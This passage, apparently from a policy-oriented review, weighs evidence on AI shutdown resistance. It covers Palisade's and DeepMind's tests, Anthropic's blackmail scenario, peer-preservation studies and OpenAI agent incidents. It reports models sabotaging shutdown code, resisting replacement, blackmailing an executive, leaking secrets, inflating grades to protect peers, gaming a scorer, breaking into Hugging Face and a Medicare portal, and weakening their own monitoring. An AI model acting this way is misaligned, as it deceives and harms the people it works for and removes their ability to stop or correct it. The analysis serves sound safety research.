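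Thorstad sides with DeepMind and argues that Palisade's data do little to support fears of catastrophe, because the task involved no significant harm, the data come from a single study of a single task, the resistance came largely from Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed it in other models. The first two points hold for the study as published. The point about clearer instructions is fair for the user prompt, where o3 and GPT-5 nearly always complied, but less so for the system prompt, where most models became more likely to resist.

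On the fourth point, Thorstad treats the message about wiping and replacing the model as a reason for the shutdown, and infers that giving reasons helps. But the message was given together with the clarified priority, which had already brought compliance to 100%, so the experiment cannot show that the reason added anything.

### Survival, finishing the task, or confusion

If a model valued its own continued running, the threat of deletion should make it resist shutdown more, and it should keep resisting after it has finished the maths problems. Palisade's 2025 report contains evidence for the first prediction. When the researchers added that the computer held the only copy of the model and that the model would never run again, every model they tested interfered with shutdown substantially more often. Referring to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself" reduced resistance in o3,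 but not in the other models.

Most of the other evidence goes against a strong survival drive. In Google DeepMind's tests, threatening to wipe the model had no effect once the priority was clear, and resistance vanished when the task was already complete. A reader of the Palisade report rewrote the prompt as a scoring rule that gave a model points for allowing a shutdown. Adding the "never run again" line to that version did not noticeably increase resistance. The line had a larger effect in Palisade's version, but the models may have been responding to a melodramatic cue, since Palisade's researchers thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fiction. A weak preference for survival that clear instructions override would also fit all these results.

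Better evidence for such a preference comes from a test with no shutdown script. Migliarini and colleagues, in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), asked models whether an organisation should keep its current AI system or replace it. In one version the model answering was the current system, and in the other it was the proposed replacement. A model judging on merit should give the same recommendation in both roles. Across 1,000 scenarios, most of the models trained to follow instructions reversed their advice to favour themselves more than 40% of the time. The bias was greatest where the replacement was less than 2% better. The task-completion explanation does not obviously account for this bias. But the test concerns advice, and a model may simply argue for whichever role it receives. Giving biased advice in a close comparison is also very different from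 disabling an off switch.

Palisade thinks the most likely cause is training that rewards finishing tasks. Developers improve reasoning models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and an automatic grader rewards correct answers. A model can therefore earn rewards by getting around an obstacle to reach a solution, but it earns nothing for stopping. Petr Lebedev, a spokesperson for Palisade, told ScienceAlert that a shutdown notice "just reads like another obstacle" to such a model.

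This explanation fits the control experiment, in which models with nothing left to finish let themselves be shut down. It also fits the models' own accounts. When Palisade asked them to explain their actions, many admitted the sabotage and said they needed to complete the task. But those accounts are weak evidence. One model reported that it had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when it had been told to do the opposite. Neither Palisade nor DeepMind ran a direct test, which would compare two versions of the same model, one of which had also received rewards for stopping on request.

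Confusion about which instruction ranks higher explains why rewording made such a large difference, but not why the shutdown instruction worked less well in the system prompt, where it should have ranked higher. It also does not fit Grok 4's 67% result very well, unless the confusion was about whether the whole scene was a game.

The control experiment cannot separate confusion from a trained habit of finishing tasks, because once the task is over, the instructions no longer conflict and the model has nothing left to finish. Both could easily contribute, as training could determine how much weight a model gives to finishing, and the wording could determine whether an instruction to stop outweighs it.

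Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), a study that Rajamanoharan and Nanda advised, attribute the resistance to unclear instructions. As a rule of thumb, they propose that if clarifying the task's priorities removes a behaviour, the ambiguity probably caused it. They applied similar reasoning to another apparent case of self-preservation, in which models did badly on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead to retraining. The instructions could be read as asking for a low score. Clarifying them cut the rate of deliberate failure from 60.5% to 4.2% in DeepSeek R1 and from 31.6% to zero in o3.

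The rule works well for identifying a model's goals, but less well for judging whether a behaviour is dangerous, because people who deploy agents routinely write unclear instructions. DeepMind's researchers agree. They class the result as an accident risk, in which neither the user nor the model intends the harm, and call the original observation a legitimate concern.

This dispute stems from a disagreement about the theory that systems with goals will avoid being switched off. One critic of the DeepMind post argued that the models had followed exactly the reasoning the theory predicts and explicit instructions had merely outweighed it. The DeepMind researcher who replied accepted that this kind of reasoning was at work, but distinguished a goal that a user sets for one session from a lasting goal that a model carries from one job to the next. Users can limit a goal they set themselves, for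 instance by writing that shutdown always comes first, but a lasting goal might override any such limit.

The critic was still concerned, because a model with no lasting goal could work out afresh in each session that avoiding shutdown is useful. Palisade's data cannot settle this, but they support Russell's view over LeCun's on the narrower point from the previous section, since models that nobody had programmed to protect themselves disabled a shutdown to finish a maths quiz.

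### A robot dog and the models of 2026

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (2026) describes a test in which a language model controlled a patrolling robot dog and could see through its camera. When the model saw a person press a shutdown button, it sometimes altered the code that would have switched the robot off. It did so in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance in simulation but did not end it.

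Ten trials are too few to estimate the frequency precisely, since a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with true rates from about 7% to 65%. The demonstration does show that the behaviour also occurs outside maths problems. The button's design was also flawed, because it worked only through software that the model could edit. A switch that cut the battery's connection to the motors would have worked whatever the model did to the code.

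*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, tested models in conditions closer to ordinary work. The researchers took recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks, inserted a request to stop at some point in each one and had a model respond. The six requests included a bare order to stop, a production emergency and a warning that the budget was almost spent. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from the authorised operator. The researchers ran 63,000 of these tests on seven models.

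They failed to stop in 0.8% of tests based on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, and in 3.6% of tests based on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The rate was 1.4% in recorded conversations between developers and coding agents, which other AI models found harder to recognise as tests.

The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests with no signature check. In a third set, they hid a fake shutdown request in a file or database result the agent would read while working, so the right response was to keep working. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were as follows.

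| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

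Some apparent disobedience is therefore caution. Without a way to check who was asking, Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests to stop, but it also ignored all but one of the fakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for nearly everybody, which would let a stranger halt a company's agents by planting a sentence in a spreadsheet. Perez describes a deployed agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. A law that rewarded developers only for high rates of stopping would encourage them to build systems that obey impostors.

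The signature check removes much of the uncertainty about whether a shutdown request is authorised, so the remaining failures help in comparing the explanations. In the recorded conversations, 61% of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, or roughly 175 cases in 21,000 tests. In one example, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Across the three sets of recordings, the model stated that the task took priority in between 12% and 26% of failures. These cases are the clearest signs of a habit of finishing tasks that persists even when the shutdown request is clear and authorised.

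Models also still get confused. In 18.5% of the failures on recorded conversations, the model agreed to stop and then chose the option to postpone. One budget warning included an instruction to stop, but Kimi K3 hurried to finish before the money ran out. In just over half of the failures on SWE-bench Verified, the model gave no reason.

Comparing Grok 4's 72% with Grok 4.6's 0.4% is misleading because the tests measure different things. Biyani and colleagues recorded whether a model stopped when asked, and gave it no shutdown mechanism to tamper with. An agent that hid its mistakes so that nobody asked it to stop would have received a perfect score. Their results show that most of these models nearly always obey an authenticated request to stop during programming work, and that a few are noticeably less reliable. Nobody has yet published a rerun of the full Palisade experiment on the same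 models.

Perez cites a lower figure from a benchmark of realistic and harmless scenarios, in which models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. This was one of the lowest rates among the kinds of misbehaviour the benchmark covered. Perez adds that no rates exist for real use.

### The four questions

Only some of the tests gave the models a clear shutdown instruction. Without one, o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs and Grok 4 in 92.6%, so these results show resourcefulness in removing an obstacle but cannot show disobedience. Grok 4 did have a clear instruction when it resisted in 67% of trials, as did the models that carried on after verifying a request from their operator.

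Palisade's strongest evidence is of interference, in which models altered or replaced the means of stopping them. This goes well beyond continuing to work after a shutdown message. The newer models that ignored or postponed a shutdown request did not interfere in this way, but their test gave them no chance to.

All of this happened in tests. Palisade did not design its environment to produce one particular answer, but the setup was odd enough that Gemini treated it as a possible puzzle, and DeepMind showed that a few sentences could completely change the results. The percentages are therefore nearly useless for predicting how often a deployed agent would resist. The models' tendency to put an unfinished task ahead of a weakly worded instruction to stop is harder to dismiss as a test artefact, because milder signs of it have now appeared in recordings of ordinary programming work.

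The experimenters could have stopped any of these systems at any moment by closing the sandbox, which they controlled from outside, so no one lost control under the definitions that require recovery to be difficult. Palisade judged in July 2025 that the models of the time posed no significant threat. The shutdown mechanism that failed was one the model could reach, so a public body inspecting an agent should first ask whether the agent can edit, disable or delay its own off switch. If the developer offers test results as reassurance, the inspector should ask for the exact wording and position of the shutdown instruction, the number of runs and the number of failed attempts at interference. The inspector should also have the test repeated with the instructions the developer's customers use.

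## Anthropic's blackmail test and the dispute over staged scenarios

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a test in which models put pressure on a person, rather than tampering with a file as models had in Palisade's experiments. Each model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company, where it read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Several leading models usually threatened to expose the affair. Critics say the researchers wrote a scenario in which blackmail was the obvious next move, so the results reveal little about how an agent would behave in a real office.

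### An affair and a five o'clock deadline

Anthropic first described the behaviour in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on testing that it published with the model. The following month, Aengus Lynch and colleagues published a study of 16 models from several companies. They used the term "agentic misalignment" for the problem of agents pursuing their own aims against the wishes of the people they work for.

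*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib 2025) reports that each model received access to the company's email and, in most versions, a harmless goal such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. One message showed that Kyle, an executive, planned to wipe the model at 5pm and install a new one. Another contained evidence of his affair. In some versions, emails also showed that colleagues had tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, so the model had reason to think ordinary persuasion would fail.

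Nobody told the models to use blackmail. But Fortune (2025) reported that the test's design left Opus 4 only two real options, blackmail or accepting its replacement, and that the researchers had encouraged it to consider the long-term consequences of its response.

The table combines the rates that Fortune and the news site iAfrica reported. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, misunderstood the original scenario, so the researchers gave them an adapted one.

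| Model | Scenario | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Original | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Original | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Original | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | Original | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | Original | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Original | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Adapted | 12% |
| o3 | Adapted | 9% |
| o4-mini | Adapted | 1% |

The range that commentators usually quote, 79% to 96%, covers one model from each of five companies and not all 16.

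The models also rank very differently than they did in Palisade's test. OpenAI's o3 readily sabotaged Palisade's shutdown but blackmailed Kyle in only 9% of runs. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96%, though by default it had left Palisade's script alone. o3 was given an adapted scenario, which may explain part of its low rate. Even so, if a single drive to survive caused both results, the same models should have scored high on both tests.

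### The threat of replacement and the conflict of goals

The researchers varied two conditions to see whether a model was reacting to its own replacement or to a conflict between its goal and the company's.

In one version, the model learned that its successor would have exactly the same goals, yet blackmail rates remained high. This looks like evidence that the models valued their own survival, because an agent that cared only about its task should have accepted a successor that would do the task at least as well. But a model that doubts what it is told about its successor still has a task-based reason to resist. In one run, Opus 4 wrote that it could not verify Kyle's assurance about the new system, and that the wipe would end its ability to carry out its mandate.

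The researchers also tested a conflict of goals without a threat, in a corporate espionage scenario. The company now opposed the goal it had given the model, and an apparent competitor asked the model for confidential plans. The researchers made clear that refusing would not lead to the model's replacement. All 16 models still leaked the plans at least occasionally, so serious misconduct did not depend on a threat to the model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked them in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models did so in 99% or 100%.

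In the control condition, where models faced neither a threat nor a conflict, none attempted blackmail, and the only leak was by Llama 4 Maverick, in one sample out of a hundred. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that models blackmail anyone whose secrets they find. However, Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, cites a follow-up by Gomez (2025) in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 sometimes used sensitive information as leverage even though nothing threatened them or their goals.

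In the most extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen. The models could cancel the automatic call for help, and on average they cancelled it about 60% of the time. The rate was 94% for DeepSeek-R1 and zero for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Salib, who takes the study's results very seriously, concedes that this was the scenario a model was most likely to recognise as fake.

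### When a model suspects a test

In another experiment, the researchers prompted models to consider, before acting, whether they were in an evaluation. The models blackmailed less often in runs where they suspected the scenario was fake, and Opus 4 blackmailed significantly more often when it wrote that the situation was real. Salib infers that models may behave worse in real use than in tests.

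That inference is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the runs were classed as "real" or "tests" by the models' own judgments, not by researcher assignment. Whatever led a model to call a scene fake, such as an unusually suspicious line of reasoning, could also have made it more cautious about blackmail.

Evaluation awareness can also bias a result in either direction. Suppose a model would attempt blackmail in 10% of real situations of this kind, and recognises half of its tests. If it never attempts blackmail when it recognises a test, the measured rate will be 5%. If it instead acts out the story the tester seems to have written, and attempts blackmail in 90% of those runs, the measured rate will be 50%.

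Researchers cannot solve this by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity and tried it on six open-weight models. Given one test question and one message from a real conversation, the detector at its best setting identified the test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no written sign of suspecting a test, and the detector's readings barely predicted which answers did. A model may therefore register the difference without mentioning it, though the detector could be responding partly to format, since benchmark questions often look unlike ordinary chat.

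Evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. Heidari and colleagues cite work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that it had little effect on benchmark results in open-weight reasoning models. They also cite Schoen and colleagues, who found that reasoning about being in a test made models less likely to act covertly. An outside evaluator once declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were not reliable.

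### Washoe, Nim and the trouble with anecdotes

A month after Anthropic's study, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a critique of research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

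A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Moments like this persuaded many researchers that apes could build new phrases. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between another chimp, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly demanding an orange.

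Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the AI studies. Striking anecdotes are repeated more often than the details that qualify them. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the TaskRabbit website and lied to get help with a test designed to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested the site and done the browsing. Many studies also lack a control condition or a clear theory of what would count as scheming. A model given conflicting instructions may waver between them, which would not alarm researchers if the choice were between two desserts instead of between finishing a task and shutting down. Words such as "willing" and "pretending" also attribute to the models intentions that the experiments have not established.

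Some of this criticism does not apply to the blackmail study, which reported rates across many models rather than a few selected transcripts and included a control with neither a threat nor a conflict of goals. The criticism of its staging is much stronger. Summerfield and colleagues point out that, according to the study's own supplementary material, the scenario closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under heavy pressure. A control without a threat cannot show whether the model reacted to the danger of replacement or to a plot in which a threat and a compromising secret appear in the same inbox.

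In the role-play objection, Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. The audience cannot learn from the performance what the actor believes or how the actor will behave offstage.

Anthropic's later research gives this objection some support. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on how its training data portrayed AI characters, many of them from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

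The Next Web (2026) answers that Kyle would receive the same letter whether a survival motive or an imitation of one had produced it. That is right about the harm, since an agent that can send real email can do harm even while playing a role. But if role-play is the cause, the risk depends on how closely real situations resemble the stories a model has learned, and regulators cannot tell how common those situations are from the blackmail rate in one carefully written inbox.

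### What a staged test can establish

The defence of staged tests resembles the case for crash-testing cars. Engineers drive a car into a wall to find out what breaks, even though few drivers will hit a wall that way. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes its own staged failures as early warning signs that developers should measure and reduce before giving agents more authority.

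This is a good reason both to run such tests and not to read their percentages as forecasts. Like a car crash test, they can show how a system fails, but only records from real use can show how often it does. Unlike a car, an AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

The kind of coercion seen in the blackmail test has since occurred outside a laboratory. Lynch and colleagues describe a case in which a volunteer for matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code proposed by an AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to force them to change their mind. Nobody was trying to shut the agent down, so the case is evidence of coercion but not of self-preservation.

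### Lower rates, and what training achieved

Small changes to the scenario produce very different results. Hryszko ran a simplified version in which the model answered once instead of acting over several turns, with 200 trials per condition. Claude Opus 4 used some form of coercion in 2% of trials, Grok 4 in 5.5%, GPT-4o in none and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.5%. The fall from 96% to 2% for Opus 4 could reflect the simpler scenario, different tools or changes Anthropic made after the original study.

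Gemini's rate fell to 19% when it was told that its colleagues trusted it. Hryszko attributes this to the friendlier relationship, but the added text also assured the model that it was not in a test, so the drop could be due to either change or both.

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when prompts did not emphasise how important the goal was. According to the same research, businesses almost never write prompts with that emphasis.

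Anthropic has also trained the behaviour out of its models, at least on its own tests. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the original failure came from a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of conversations and hardly covered agents that use tools. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios. Its average rate of misconduct across three staged tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

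A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well despite being quite unlike the tests. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

How far the improvement carried over depended on the training method. Training on close copies of the test scenarios lowered the test score but did not reduce misconduct in a broader automated audit. Training on the advice examples gave better results on that audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on close copies, almost never attempted blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

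This affects how much weight a public body should give to a perfect score. The Next Web reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score of zero on Anthropic's test. But Haiku 4.5 had trained on scenarios like those in the test. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic also declined to publish full results for that model because its responses so often described the situation as a test. Later models did not train on those scenarios, so their zeros are stronger evidence. Even so, Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful autonomous action in situations their tests do not cover. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. A regulator who receives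 a score of zero should ask whether the developer trained the model on similar scenarios, and should request results on scenarios that were not in its training.

New scenarios still produce failures in 2026 models. Lynch and colleagues put twelve models in charge of an experiment at a fictional AI laboratory. In the scenario, managers had overruled the model's ethical objections to the experiment. In 11 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work while presenting it as legitimate. In one, it replaced a key file with zeros so that the procedure ran normally but had no effect, then reported success. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did. Most models sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission but told the team.

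Lynch and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, because they had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, partly by testing drafts on Gemini 3.1 Pro itself. Each model had 20 runs, so one that never acted covertly in them could still do so roughly 15% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether the suspicion had any effect.

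### Models that protect other models

In spring 2026, Yujin Potter and colleagues at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested whether models would resist the shutdown of another model. According to Kahn, one model graded a second model's work or managed the files containing that model's weights. If the first model did its job faithfully, the second would be shut down. The instructions did not mention protecting the second model or stress the importance of any goal.

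All seven models protected the other model in some runs, by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the records showed that the two models had worked well together. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and call the shutdown unethical. Gemini 3 Pro was also more likely to disable its own shutdown mechanism when it had information about another model (31% of trials, compared with 1% without it).

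A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), confirmed that models protect their peers, and do so more when they have had a good working relationship with them, but could not confirm the size of the effect. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original results by more than 20 percentage points. When Potter's team reran that model with an unchanged set-up, their results changed too.

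The replication also replaced the second model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This counts against the idea that AI systems are loyal to their own kind, and suggests a more general reluctance to harm a colleague, perhaps because the models apply their training to avoid harm too broadly. Whatever the reason, a supervising agent that inflates grades to protect a colleague gives its employer false reassurance, which is a practical problem because companies increasingly use one agent to check another.

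### A threat made before any instruction

In Anthropic's blackmail test, the model learned of the plan to wipe it by reading other people's email. Nobody told it to stop work or allow the wipe, so the result can't show disobedience to a shutdown instruction, clear or unclear. The original study does show some disobedience to other instructions. Hryszko notes that telling the model not to endanger people reduced the harmful behaviour but didn't end it.

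The interference was still serious. The model threatened the person who was going to shut it down, though it left the shutdown mechanism alone. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem covers such threats because they are attempts to keep anyone from pressing the shutdown button.

The blackmail took place in a test built to provoke it. The matplotlib case shows that an agent can try to coerce someone in the real world, but that dispute was over rejected code, not shutdown.

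People could have stopped the model at any time. Even within the story, it could block the wipe only by changing Kyle's mind, so the company's weakness was that one person with a secret could call off the shutdown. Gomez found that giving ten models an independently run channel for raising concerns cut their overall blackmail rate from 38.73% to 1.21%. A public body could ask companies that deploy agents to provide such a channel, let more than one person order a shutdown, and prevent the agent from accessing those people's private correspondence.

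## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026: broken restrictions without a clear wish to survive

In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, entered a restricted part of an Australian government website and switched off software that watched for misbehaviour. Unlike Palisade's and Anthropic's tests of how models react to shutdown, these incidents were not staged, so they are better evidence of how agents behave at work. OpenAI attributes most of the behaviour to agents pushing too hard to finish their tasks, while some critics call it loss of control. Both can be right, because an agent can escape its operator's control without aiming to keep itself running.

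### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and use security flaws in software. Each agent attacked a practice target to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had got in. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without internet access. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards its customers get so it could measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

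OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it trace the trouble back to May.

| Dates | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left one another notes on an internal server during training, and reached the internet | A team at OpenAI noticed both in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | An alert led staff to the agents, but they let the test run on |
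| 4–7 July | Crashed the server through heavy use | OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, returned to the internet and found Hugging Face users' access keys | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Kept working on OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
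| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, find the link and go public |

OpenAI missed at least two chances to stop this early. The team that saw the first message board in May did not explain its significance clearly enough to the leaders who handled the July outage. On 27 June, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym and its message board but advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signals. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it found evidence that the attackers were its own agents.

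By then the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied private test data, some of which they made public. They had gone from a single server process to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

Hugging Face gave a similar account before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish, reaching a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and access keys). The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets users download. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that staff reconstructed the attack from about 17,600 logged events. The Decoder's *After Hugging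 Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that they had contacted the FBI before OpenAI came forward. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, then said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI's first explanation was that the models had become "hyperfocused" on finding the test's solutions (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI then let three outside researchers read the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that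 about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Most of those agents were trying to fool the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce a correct flag without solving the task, and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their records and reject any flag obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find clues about this check, which OpenAI had not built into its version of ExploitGym.

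The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' earlier attempts, and 66 in getting credentials or infrastructure for general use. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents. These counts are rough. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasoning, and that model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions than to interest in the scorer, though the two motives often overlapped.

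Impossible tasks made matters worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an unsolvable task and a large budget had plenty of time to look for workarounds, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they reasoned.

Unclear instructions explain much of what Palisade saw, but they do not explain these agents' behaviour. The agents had instructions to exploit one particular flaw in one particular target, and many recognised that they were going further. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. A few refused to take part after reading the board, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on it for some hours before the attack quickly joined in.

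Training is a better explanation, and OpenAI has evidence for it that Palisade lacked. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original through a flaw in the set-up, copied it and earned a high reward. OpenAI's review found that this sort of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. This fits Palisade's explanation of its own results, but it is only a trend within one run.

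### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some agents took actions likely to end their own runs, which they should have avoided if they valued their own survival. The group was trying to find out how the scorer worked and whether an agent could replace its own target with an easier one. Because these experiments could ruin the chances of any agent that tried them, agents recruited volunteers with little time left. One message told a volunteer to proceed only if it would accept "permadeath", and the volunteer went ahead. Another agent tried to force its own sandbox to reset and never reported back.

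Some volunteers hesitated. One had a large budget left and asked itself whether ending its run would mean giving up its chance of passing. Others urged it on, and it concluded "Sacrifice rational" because it had already seen a flag it believed would disqualify it and thought it had little to lose.

That reasoning is evidence against the agents valuing survival as an end in itself, but it is consistent with the theory that agents protect themselves as a means to a goal. An agent that thinks it can no longer pass has little to gain by continuing to run. Bostrom had also expected software that copies itself easily to care less about any one copy, and these agents were among tens of thousands running at once. The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more time.

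The theory was more accurate about resources. It predicts that agents with many different goals will seek resources useful for almost any goal, and the agents did spend much of their effort on credentials, internet access and control of machines. A public body that watched only for attempts to avoid shutdown would have missed this behavior, which caused the damage.

No one knows how the agents would have responded to a real attempt to stop them, because no one sent them a shutdown instruction during the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. The agents did not appear to expect it, so they had no opportunity to resist.

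### The Medicare portal

In an earlier incident, on 18 June, an OpenAI research model was looking into the cost of public healthcare in Australia when it entered parts of a Medicare statistics portal that the government says were not public. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two weeks later.

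The Australian government and OpenAI disagree about what the model did. The government says the model hacked the portal and opened both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI says the model reached aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese also said the model had written files to an internal server. OpenAI's account did not support this claim, and investigators were still examining it when Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) was published. Both sides say there is no evidence that the model reached patients' records.

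The claim about written files matters most, because altering a government server would be more serious than reading a little too much from the portal, even if the model never saw a patient's name. The portal exists to give anyone anonymous access to statistics, so reading too much there did limited harm. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that three other government systems may also have been affected.

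Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The criticism is fair, but the 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to discover what its model had done and the time it then took to tell anyone. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, and a legal deadline would shorten the second. Some of the later delay was in Canberra, judging by the officials' emails and texts that Information Age drew on for *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

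In these accounts, the model broke a restriction to answer a research question. None of them describes anyone trying to stop the model, or the model trying to avoid being stopped.

### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI disclosed two cases that are more closely related to shutdown, because people can't stop an agent if they don't know it is misbehaving. Both happened during routine coding inside the company.

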